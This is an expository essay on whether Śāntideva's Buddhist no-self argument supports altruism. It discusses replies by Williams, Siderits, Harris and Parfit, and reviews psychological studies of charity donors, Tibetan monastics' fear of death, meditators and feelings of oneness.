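3. I may say that the future sufferer will be me. This is a mistake, because the one who dies is not the one who is reborn (98).
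4. I may say that each sufferer should look after his own pain. But the foot's pain is not the hand's, and the hand protects the foot (99).
5. A series, such as a queue, and a collection, such as an army, are unreal. A person is only a series and a collection, so nobody exists for a suffering to belong to (101).
6. Sufferings without owners do not divide into mine and other people's, so we should prevent suffering simply because it is suffering (102).
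7. Everyone agrees that we should prevent suffering. If we should prevent any of it, we should prevent all of it (103).

An early commentator, Prajñākaramati, explains the fifth step with the example of a line of ants. From a distance the line may look like a thread, but it is only one ant after another.

The first four steps are weak on their own. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, point out that when asked what is so special about my suffering, I can still answer "it is mine". Against the second and third steps, they argue that I am causally connected to my future self in a way that I am not connected to other people. If I drink too much tonight, I will have the hangover tomorrow, and nobody else will. Hands protect feet because both belong to one working body, and a crowd of people is not obviously like that. The comparison fits the Hogan twins, whose brains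 are joined, much better than it fits Ana and Ben.

A fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, rGyal tshab, thought that the early verses put the burden of proof on the egoist. On this reading, suffering is bad and everyone alike wants to avoid it, so anyone who favours himself must name a relevant difference between himself and others. This argument doesn't depend on no-self. But as Priest and his co-authors note, its first premise has to mean that suffering is bad no matter whose it is, which the egoist disputes. Sidgwick's egoist, for example, says only that his happiness is good *for him*.

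The hand and foot example also fits poorly with the claim that suffering has no owner, perhaps because the poem was revised. An older, shorter version contains the example but not most of verses 100 to 113. In that version the bodhisattva learns to treat all beings as parts of one body, and the idea that suffering belongs to no one comes in the added verses. Priest and colleagues think the reviser was a different person with different views, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it was probably Śāntideva himself. Either way, the argument combines two ideas, that the self is much larger than we thought and that there is no self.

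### Pain without a sufferer

The modern debate is largely a response to Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism. His *Altruism and Reality* (1998) subtitles its main chapter on these verses "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path". His first objection is that no-self doesn't rule out selfishness. Ana can put herself first as long as she can tell herself from Ben, and conventional differences are enough for that. Williams writes, "if we are different persons, I can still be selfish." He concludes that the argument works only if persons are unreal even conventionally. But then there would be nobody for a bodhisattva to help, no bodhisattva to do the helping, and no way to tell the person in pain from the person who is comfortable.

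His second objection is that pain without a subject makes no sense. Pain is a state that someone must be in, or a change that someone must undergo. A toothache feels like something only because it feels like something to the person who has it.

Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, defends Śāntideva as a reductionist. Siderits answers the first objection by keeping persons as conventionally real and asking what purpose the convention serves. Children are at first indifferent when their parents say "You'll be sorry tomorrow", because they have to learn to treat tomorrow's pain as their own. The lesson is worthwhile because it prevents suffering. The events that make up Ana today are well placed to prevent gum disease in the events that will make up Ana in ten years, but only because of where they happen to be. When she can prevent Ben's pain as easily, her reason for looking after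 her own future applies equally to him. On this account, the bodhisattva's training completes childhood training by extending this concern to other people.

This is an attractive account of why people might extend their concern, but it assumes that the concept of a person exists to reduce suffering. Williams replied that Buddhists regard thinking of oneself as an enduring person as a cause of suffering, not a remedy for it. A defender can answer that the harm comes from clinging to a self, and that using a name for a series of events is harmless. A second problem is that evolution would have favoured concern for one's own future whether or not it reduced suffering overall. Siderits can say he is justifying the convention, not describing its history. But the egoist never accepted that justification, and will ask why total suffering should be the test.

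Williams also doubted that anyone could sort events into persons without already having the idea of a person. Causal links alone don't seem to be enough, since they also run between people, as when Ana's sneeze startles Ben into dropping a cup. Siderits replies that we should group events so that the links within each group are as dense as possible. The sneeze also relieves Ana's nose, and that relief affects much else in her, whereas Ben's startled ear will soon be in another room, where her nose can't affect it. This is a good answer, but it has a drawback. If causal density marks out persons, the line between Ana and Ben follows a real pattern in the world, even if the word "person" is conventional.

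Siderits replies to the second objection that every pain has a sufferer at the conventional level. Pain occurs without one only at the ultimate level, because there the pain and the awareness of it are separate events and neither is a subject. He adds that Williams's account is unstable, because Williams says that pain has an intrinsic painful nature but also seems to define it by what it does, such as making an organism attend to an injury. If a bat, a human and a robot can all be in pain through different mechanisms, then what makes something a pain depends on the underlying mechanism, and pain looks like a construction too.

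That may be a problem for Williams, but it doesn't help Śāntideva. If pains are constructions like persons, the sixth step cannot appeal to anything more real than Ana. Madhyamaka philosophers already hold that pains and persons are equally unreal ultimately. Priest and his co-authors observe that if we may ignore whatever exists only conventionally, we may ignore suffering. Siderits suggests that the eighth chapter is a provisional lesson in Abhidharma terms, which the ninth corrects with the doctrine that everything is equally empty. This might also answer Williams's worry that a bodhisattva who thinks nobody is there would seem cold to the people she helps. If pains are no more real than persons, she has no reason to attend to the pain instead of the person.

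Strawson's "thin" subject, which exists only while it is having experience, offers a compromise that neither side adopts. Ana's pain would have a subject, as Williams requires, but no lasting owner, as the chariot argument requires. Compassion would be for someone, if only for a moment. But the sixth step would no longer follow as Śāntideva states it, because different sufferings would belong to different subjects. He could say only that no suffering belongs to a self that lasts long enough for selfish concern to make sense.

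### Egoism or indifference

In *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Harris (2011) agrees with Siderits that Śāntideva does not deny conventional persons. But he thinks the argument fails whether or not the conventional self matters. If it matters, Ana may put her own future first, since she is conventionally the same person as her future self. If it is only a fiction and doesn't matter, it is unclear why she should care about anyone's future pain, including her own.

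Śāntideva saw the second possibility. In the version on Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103*, he concludes that if we need not avoid suffering, then we need not avoid our own either. He rules this out only by saying that everyone agrees we should. Harris replies that people may agree because they think suffering happens to lasting people. He sets out two common beliefs:

- We ought to remove suffering, whoever has it, if this doesn't demand too much of us.
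- It is not wrong to give our own welfare some priority.

Śāntideva uses no-self to undermine the second belief and then relies on the first. Harris thinks this is cherry-picking, because no-self may undermine both. He imagines a world where suffering occurs only in mental flashes unconnected to any other mental event, and says he has no intuition that we ought to remove this suffering. Adding causal links between the flashes would make the example more like our world, but if those links are what makes suffering matter, each stream of flashes has a reason to favour itself, and egoism returns.

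An opponent could even deny that pain without a self is bad. Some runners relish the exhaustion of a marathon, so perhaps a sensation becomes suffering only when a self objects to it. Harris is unconvinced, since a root canal without anaesthetic, or a moment of deep depression, seems bad however one interprets it. But he thinks a state can be bad without anyone being obliged to remove it.

The threat of indifference seems weaker than Harris suggests. A vet doesn't ask whether a mouse has an enduring self before giving it an anaesthetic, and few people would think her kindness mistaken if they learned that the mouse had none. Our belief that pain is bad seems to depend more on a sufferer existing at the time than on that sufferer lasting. The test is imperfect, because the vet does think there is a mouse, and the mouse will outlive the pain. But it suggests that someone can stop believing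 in lasting selves and still have a reason to prevent pain.

The threat of egoism is more serious. The dense causal links between Ana today and Ana next month exist whether or not anyone calls them a person. Buddhists rely on such links too. According to Siderits, a reborn person deserves the results of a dead person's deeds because the two belong to one causal series. If causal links can justify that, they could presumably justify some special concern for one's own future. Śāntideva's last step also leaves out the position most people hold, that every pain matters but one's own future pains may matter somewhat more. No-self removes one reason for this position, the belief in a deep owner, but not the reason that causal links provide.

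### An argument or an exercise?

Harris suggests that the verses may not be meant as a proof. Śāntideva argues with opponents in the chapter on wisdom, but these verses are in the chapter on meditation. In *Altruism in the Charnel Ground*, Harris points out that most of that chapter's other verses are meditations for weakening attachment to ordinary life and increasing compassion. If these verses are meditations too, the dilemma disappears. Someone who has already decided to help everyone can think "there is no self" when she feels selfish, and think of suffering people when she feels indifferent.

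Śāntideva recommends something very like this elsewhere. In the ninth chapter, an objector asks whose task it is to relieve suffering if no beings exist. Śāntideva concedes that the effort rests on a delusion, but keeps the delusion for the sake of ending suffering. He adds that if the delusion starts to feed self-attachment, one should meditate on the absence of self. In the chapter on patience, he quells anger similarly, by reflecting that the person who provoked it is a product of causes, not an independent agent.

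There is also evidence against this reading. The reviser moved the older verses from a chapter on effort to the meditation chapter, so their author did not write them for a chapter on meditation. Prajñākaramati analyses them as formal reasoning. Buddhist meditation can also consist of going through an argument until it sinks in, so the verses could be both a proof and an exercise.

If they are only an exercise, we can't use them to show that selfishness is irrational, because an exercise can work even if the thought behind it is false, as when a nervous speaker imagines the audience is made up of old friends. Finnigan also notes that defenders of this reading still need to explain how realising the truth of no-self changes a person's feelings and conduct. We would need surveys and experiments to find out whether it does.

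### What Parfit took from the Buddha

Parfit printed Nāgasena's reply to the king in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* and thought the Buddha would have agreed with him. They agree that a person is nothing more than connected physical and mental events. In verse 97, Śāntideva also asks almost the same question that Sidgwick asked the egoist about his own future.

Parfit left open whether Relation R gives Ana a reason for special concern about her future, but Śāntideva holds that she has no such reason. Among modern reductionists, he is closer to Perry, who defends something like the Extreme Claim.

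Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015), in *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, describe another difference between Parfit and Śāntideva's tradition. They say that Parfit still assigns interests to separate stages of the self even when he takes the self apart, whereas philosophers in Śāntideva's tradition see the boundary between self and other as at best a convention of little importance, and interests as shared from the start.

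The added verses also rely more heavily than Parfit did on the idea that a complete description of reality could leave persons out. Parfit gave up this idea in 1999 because such a description would leave out part of the thought "I am cold". A Buddhist could answer that the thought occurs but that what it represents is only conventionally true, just as a full description of a dream can mention a dragon that doesn't exist. But this assumes that the "I" in the thought is like the dragon, which the critic denies.

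Verse 97 has the same gap as Parfit's argument about compensation. It puts Ana's future self and Ben in the same position, but Ana could respond by caring less about her future, without caring any more about Ben.

Śāntideva and Parfit also apply their conclusions to different decisions. Parfit asks when someone may impose a burden on one person for another's benefit, as the dentist would by taking Ana's gum tissue for Ben. Śāntideva addresses someone deciding how to live, who may accept the burden herself. If pains have no owners, though, nothing in verse 102 rules out taking Ana's tissue.

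### One self instead of none

In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (2002), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Wetlesen tries to save the argument by building on the older verses. He challenges Williams's assumption that a conventional person has to be an individual. As Finnigan describes his proposal, the conventional self that Śāntideva recommends includes all beings, as a body includes its limbs. Egoism then does no harm, because my own interest covers everyone's. But this means that every pain is mine, whereas the added verses say that no pain is anybody's. Finnigan objects that conventional truth depends at least partly on what people ordinarily accept, and hardly anyone accepts that they feel all pain. She also remarks that the idea resembles the doctrine of Advaita Vedānta, one of Buddhism's main rivals.

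Advaita is a school of Hindu philosophy whose most famous teacher, Śaṅkara, lived at about the same time as Śāntideva. It teaches that there is ultimately one self, identical with the single reality called Brahman, and that the many separate selves are only apparent. The Hindu monk Swami Vivekānanda, who brought Advaita to Western audiences in the 1890s, concluded from this that we should help others because they are not really other than ourselves. Śāntideva would have us relieve Ben's toothache because it is nobody's, whereas Vivekānanda would have us relieve it because Ben is the same self as we are. The modern one-subject view of Zuboff and Kolak resembles Vivekānanda's in this respect.

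The blog Love of All Wisdom's *Two concepts of altruism* (2010) points out that Śaṅkara did not draw this lesson. He thought that individual selves are unreal and that one's primary goal should be one's own liberation. Buddhists were divided in the same way. Buddhaghosa, a major commentator of the fifth century, accepted no-self but didn't use it to justify altruism, although he did teach people to extend goodwill to all beings. So some thinkers derived concern for everyone from the doctrine of one self or of no self, while others held the same doctrines without drawing that conclusion. This is good evidence that neither doctrine leads to universal concern without a further premise, such as that suffering is bad whoever has it.

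The one-self route keeps ordinary prudence and only widens its scope, so its defenders don't have to explain why ownerless pain matters. But on Śaṅkara's view the one self never changes, so it is hard to see how it could have a toothache. The pain belongs to the world of appearance, along with Ana and Ben, and the natural remedy is to see through the appearance. This route can therefore also lead to indifference to Ben's toothache, unless the pain is as real as the self that supposedly has it.

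According to the blog Love of All Wisdom, Williams and the German scholar Paul Hacker, both Catholics, objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that real altruism needs real others. On that view, concern begins when one person meets another who can make claims on her. The blog compares this with an example of Korsgaard's, in which a torturer's victim asks, "How would you like it if I did that to you?" The question has force only if the torturer and the victim are two people. Śāntideva can reply that two conventional people are enough, since Ben can ask Ana the same question whether or not he ultimately has a self.

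## Belief and conduct: Tibetan monastics, charity donors and feelings of oneness

Parfit felt closer to other people after he stopped believing in a deep self, and Śāntideva may have written his verses on the hand and foot to bring about a similar change in monks. Psychologists have tested whether people in general treat others better when they doubt the lasting self or feel at one with others. The results are easy to misread, because someone who gives more to charity may care more about other people, or may only care less about her own future, for which she would otherwise have kept the money.

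### Giving away next year's money

Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, tested whether people give more when they expect to change. In Study 1, 125 people recruited online had a one-in-four chance of winning $6, and decided in advance how much they would give to Save the Children if they won. Half would receive any winnings in a week and half in a year. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far their personality, beliefs, values and goals would be the same in a year. In the year group, people who expected to change less gave less (r = −0.26). There was no such link in the week group (r = 0.04).

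The correlation is weak, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). People also gave their ratings after choosing, so a generous choice might have influenced the rating.

Study 2 dealt with the second problem by changing what 155 people believed. Some read that research shows that personal characteristics are stable, and others read that it shows they change. The researchers also asked people in the "stable" group how easily they could think of two reasons why their identity would last the year, and people in the "change" group how easily they could think of ten. Thinking of ten reasons is hard, which was meant to make people doubt that they would stay the same. The "change" group gave significantly more when the money was due in a year, but the groups gave about the same when it was due in a week.

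Study 3 repeated this with 140 Columbia University students, using only the reading passage, and got the same pattern. To measure patience, it also had students choose between a sum tomorrow and a (usually larger) sum in a year. Students who had read that people change chose the later sum in 18.0 of 32 choices on average, against 21.6 for the others. In the year group, less patient students gave more to charity (r = −0.30). The students' confidence as investors and their concern for their reputation did not explain the results.

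Suppose Ana values a dollar that a hungry child will receive next year at 60 cents, and a dollar she will receive herself next year at 90 cents. She keeps the dollar. Then she reads that she will be a very different person by next year, and now she values her own future dollar at only 50 cents. She gives the dollar away, although she cares about the child as much as before.

The week groups' results suggest that something like this happened. If reading about change had made people care more about children, they would presumably have given more of next week's money too, but they didn't. The researchers similarly think that people who feel disconnected from their future selves give those selves less weight, which leaves relatively more for others. They also assume that donors already had some wish to help. So these studies give no reason to expect Ana to be more generous with the money in her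 purse today. She might even spend more of it on herself, since the impatient students were favouring their present selves.

Feeling less connected to one's future self also has drawbacks. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) list earlier findings that people who feel continuous with their future selves study harder, manage money more prudently and exercise more. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) cite earlier findings that people who feel close to their future selves also cheat less and are less approving of unethical behaviour. The same belief might therefore make Ana more generous to a charity and less honest with Ben.

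### A friend now or oneself in thirty years

Study 4 of *Selfless giving* also measured how connected people felt to the recipient. People in Chicago listed the ten people closest to them, leaving out partners and children, and rated their connectedness to each one and to themselves at various future dates. In a separate session they made 21 hypothetical choices about dividing $155 between a friend now and themselves in the future. In a pilot study, people felt about 20 points more connected to their closest friend than to themselves in thirty years, but about 12 points less connected to their second-closest friend than to themselves in one year.

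The friend got more money in the choices where people felt relatively more connected to the friend (r = 0.71 across the 21 averages). Within individuals the correlation was much weaker, with medians of 0.10 and 0.34 depending on which task came first. The analysis included only 68 of the original 199 people, though an earlier version with 58 usable participants gave a similar result.

The rating measures only how alike two people's characters and goals are, and leaves out the first-person connections that Steuwer thinks separate people. The result therefore supports Shoemaker's view that psychological connectedness also holds between distinct persons less than it appears to.

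People also seem to favour their own futures more than similarity would explain. Molouki (2017), in *Are Future Selves Really Treated Like Others?*, compared how people share resources with others and with their future selves. Liking, similarity, need and deservingness influenced both kinds of sharing in much the same way, but people still gave their future selves what Molouki called a strong "premium".

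Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people about imaginary accidents that split one person into two. Participants divided compensation money or ruled on an inheritance, and said who the original person was. Most based their answers on memory and personality. Many said that both people were the original, which violates the transitivity of identity. So ordinary donors may not have a consistent theory of identity for a passage about change to revise.

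### The monastics who feared death most

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. Buddhism teaches that there is no lasting self, and they expected the people who rejected a lasting self most firmly to be the least afraid of death and the most generous.

The monastics did reject the idea of a lasting self. On the 0 to 100 scale from the charity studies, they rated their connection to their future selves at 6.1, averaged over a week, a year and five years, compared with 78.7 for Americans. Every one of them gave a rating of zero for their connection to themselves in five years. Asked whether they had a core self that stays the same, they averaged 1.71 out of 7, close to the 1.53 that senior Tibetan scholars gave when asked how a good Buddhist should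 answer. 95% of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

The researchers then gave people a questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four items concern self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". In another task, people imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

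| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

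The monastics feared self-annihilation more than any other group did, and nearly three-quarters of them would have kept six extra months of life for themselves even if a stranger could have had more than five extra years instead. Their fear of death in general was no higher than that of most groups. They were no less likely than the other religious groups to believe in an afterlife, so weaker belief in one can't explain the result.

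This is hard to reconcile with the charity studies. The six months the medicine offers would begin half a year from now. If people who feel disconnected from their future selves value those selves less, the monastics should have been unusually willing to give up the six months.

### Innate and philosophical belief in a self

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel like one. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a philosophical belief in the self, learned from doctrine or argument, from an innate one. Reflection can remove the philosophical belief, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate one. The researchers trace the innate belief to memory and anticipation. When someone remembers a first kiss, it seems to have happened to her, however much she has changed since. The researchers find the same feeling in Tibetan autobiographies. The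 yogi Milarepa describes coming home to find his mother's bones, and nothing in his account suggests that the grief was anyone's but his.

This explains why the monastics might fear death as much as other people. To explain why they fear it more, the researchers add that the doctrine may remove belief in a self that survives death. On this account, the monastics feel like lasting selves, as Christians and Hindus do, but don't expect to survive death. But many nonreligious Americans presumably don't expect to survive death either, and their fear of self-annihilation was only 3.33. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to deny a core self, and they feared annihilation about as much as Americans did. Something else about the monastics probably matters, such as their training, their age or life in a monastery.

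There are other possible explanations. The monastics may have answered more honestly than other people, though the researchers see no reason to think so. They may think they can do more good with six months than a random stranger could. They may also have misread the fear scale, which ran from 1 ("totally correct") to 7 ("totally incorrect") before the researchers reversed it. If they read it backwards, their score should have been 2.26, almost the same as the 2.23 that the scholars thought a good Buddhist should give. This is only a suspicion, and the results of the medicine task, which didn't use such a scale, are consistent with the fear scores as reported.

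Some of the other measures also seem unreliable. Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a comfort about death, although they believed in a core self nearly as firmly as Americans did. And when every monastic answers zero, their answers may reflect what they have learned to say.

The study covers one Buddhist tradition, and the choice about the medicine was hypothetical. Jarrett (2018), in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*, describes the participants as monks in training who meditated daily but did not have many years of practice. The study is therefore a fair test of whether learning the doctrine of no-self makes people less afraid and more generous, at least in this tradition, but it can't show the effects of many years of meditation.

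### Experienced meditators

Newer studies have tested people with far more practice. *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality* (Schweitzer, Trautwein and colleagues, 2024) compared 44 Israeli meditators in a Buddhist tradition with 52 non-meditators. The meditators came from a larger group whose members had practised for about 3,800 hours on average, though some had done little more than a hundred. Many of the meditators could weaken their sense of a boundary on request while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

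The meditators recognised emotions in faces faster than the controls. They also showed less bias in a reaction-time test that paired Arab and Jewish names with good and bad words. But when they watched short films of people suffering, they reported no more empathy or compassion than the controls did.

The researchers also predicted that the meditators who were best at dissolving the boundary would be the most prosocial. None of the measures supported this, whether the researchers judged the skill from brain activity or from interviews. The only clear link was in the opposite direction: people whose brain activity changed most were worse at recognising negative emotions (r = −0.49). Only about 33 people had the brain measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It is still the most direct test of the idea that loosening the self makes people kinder, and the researchers concluded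 that loosening the self probably does not explain the meditators' advantages.

Meditators do seem less frightened of death. One test measures the brain's automatic response to an unexpected picture. In earlier volunteers, this response faded when their own face appeared with a word about death, but not when a stranger's face did, as if the brain treated death as something that happens to others. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) reports that the brain responses of 38 meditators, apparently from the same Israeli project, suggested acceptance instead. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (2025) found that regular users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, still showed the usual pattern of denial. Yet users differ from other people in their attitudes to death. *Embracing change* (2025) attributes this to greater acceptance of impermanence,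 which was stronger in those who had experienced more ego dissolution.

This contrast fits the Buddhist distinction quite well. The ayahuasca users seem to have changed what they consciously think and feel about death without changing their automatic response, while the meditators' automatic response was different too. But people who take up meditation may have been less frightened of death to begin with. A randomised trial can rule this out, and *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports one on brief exercises. *Embracing change* cites Anālayo's work as showing that mindfulness training lowers people's explicit fear of death.

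However, people may be calm about death because they expect to continue in some form, not because they doubt the self. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators for *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*. The most common view, held by 40%, was that consciousness continues after death. Only 6.7% thought it stops, compared with 23% of the general population.

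Losing the fear of death also does not seem to make people more concerned for others. Puvia, Simione and colleagues (2026), in *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, tested 24 long-term practitioners of Sufism, the mystical branch of Islam, and 31 other Iranians who did not meditate. After writing about their own death, the Sufis were less anxious than the others. Before and after the writing, the researchers measured how much more people liked a random Chinese character when it followed a word such as "share" than when it followed one such as "keep". The preference for "share" words rose among the non-meditators and fell among the Sufis, who had started with the stronger preference. The researchers think that generosity after a reminder of death is partly a defence against fear, which the Sufis did not need. The study was small, it had no comparison group writing about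 another unpleasant topic, and liking Chinese characters is weak evidence of how much people would help others.

### Empathy or oneness

An older dispute is about why people help others in ordinary life. The American psychologist Daniel Batson argued that people who feel empathic concern for someone in need want to help for that person's sake. Robert Cialdini thought the helper might be helping herself. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued that the conditions that produce empathy also make people feel that they overlap with the other person, so their help is partly directed at the self they see in that person.

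In one experiment in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), students imagined that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They said how much help they would offer, from none to a rent-free place to live. They also rated their empathic concern and their sense of oneness with the person, partly by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Across the paper's three studies, empathy no longer predicted help once the researchers took oneness into account.

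Batson's side responded with its own experiments. In one, students read about a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy recovering from a broken leg. They felt more empathy for the child and the animals than for the student, who was the most like them. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) concludes from this that empathy for strangers may be an extension of the parental instinct to look after children.

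That is good evidence that empathy doesn't depend on likeness. It is weaker evidence against Cialdini, because a person may feel at one with her dog without being much like it, and because the experiment measured empathy, not help. Cialdini's side argued in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that an earlier set of Batson's experiments had failed to measure the rival motives properly, and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. A later paper by Maner, Luce and colleagues, *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, is subtitled "Still no evidence for altruism".

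Statistics can't easily settle this, because people feel both more empathy and more oneness with a brother than with a stranger, and when two things rise together, the one that researchers measure more accurately tends to look like the better predictor. It is also doubtful that the circles measure the oneness Cialdini's argument requires. Someone who draws herself as overlapping with her evicted brother may mean that she loves him. She doesn't think that she has been evicted too, and she offers him the spare room because he has no bed. If Cialdini is right about which feeling predicts help, this shows that closeness moves people, which Batson can accept. It doesn't show that they help because they believe they are the other person, which is what Zuboff thinks they should believe.

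### Reading that all humans are related

More recent experiments have tried to create a feeling of oneness, to see whether it makes people more likely to help. In *Unity in Diversity*, Bilgen, Zagefka and Bjornsdottir asked 164 British students how much they overlapped with all humans and with Syrian refugees, again using circles. Students who were asked about all humans before refugees reported more oneness with the refugees (3.36 against 2.69 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment with 180 students, one group read an article about how closely related all humans are and the other read about how closely related plants are. The first group felt more oneness with both Syrian and Ukrainian refugees.

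Students who read the article about humans were no more willing to donate than those who read the one about plants. On a five-point scale, their willingness to give to Syrians was 3.76, compared with 3.78 in the plant group. For Ukrainians the figures were 3.69 and 3.74. At the end the students could press a button that appeared to lead to a donation page, and the article they had read made no clear difference overall to whether they pressed it.

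Bilgen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that oneness encourages donations, because they found a positive indirect effect. They calculated it by multiplying the article's effect on oneness with refugees by the association between oneness and willingness to give. But the researchers tested only the first link experimentally. The second is a correlation, and sympathetic students may both report more oneness and be more willing to give. If the article had increased giving through oneness, the group that read it should have been more willing to give, unless the article also discouraged giving in some other way.

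Such correlations are common. Bilgen and colleagues cite studies in which people who identify with all humanity are more likely to support international charities and refugees. The experiment suggests that giving others this feeling doesn't make them more generous, at least when it is done with one article.

### What people do and what they have reason to do

Bartels and colleagues point out that philosophers make a claim about how people should respond to the belief that the self changes, and that it is a further assumption that people will respond that way. Even if every monastic had given up the medicine, that would not have shown that there is no self, or that the absence of a self is a reason for generosity. The fact that they kept it is no objection to Śāntideva's verses if the verses are a proof, since people often fail to act on sound arguments. It is a problem if the verses are an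 exercise, because an exercise has to change how people act.

A defender can reasonably reply that the exercise needs years of meditation as well as study, and the Buddhist distinction between innate and philosophical belief predates the survey. But unless the defender says how much meditation is enough, no result could count against the reply. Schweitzer's meditators averaged thousands of hours of practice, and they reported no more compassion than people who had never meditated.

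The donors in the charity studies raise the opposite problem. They behaved roughly as one would expect on Parfit's view, but their giving followed whichever passage the researchers had given them, one about change or one about stability. The passage about change would have worked just as well if it had been false. A charity could use it to raise money for children from people who had no good reason to neglect their own futures.

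Even donors who do change a great deal may not be free to discount their later selves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that if a person has less self-interested reason to care about her distant future, we should treat great imprudence as morally wrong, since a harm that she may not inflict on somebody else is one she may not inflict on her own later self either. On that view, Ana can't justify emptying her pension fund by saying that the old woman who needs it will hardly be her, because the less that woman is Ana, the more Ana's treatment of her is like her treatment of Ben.
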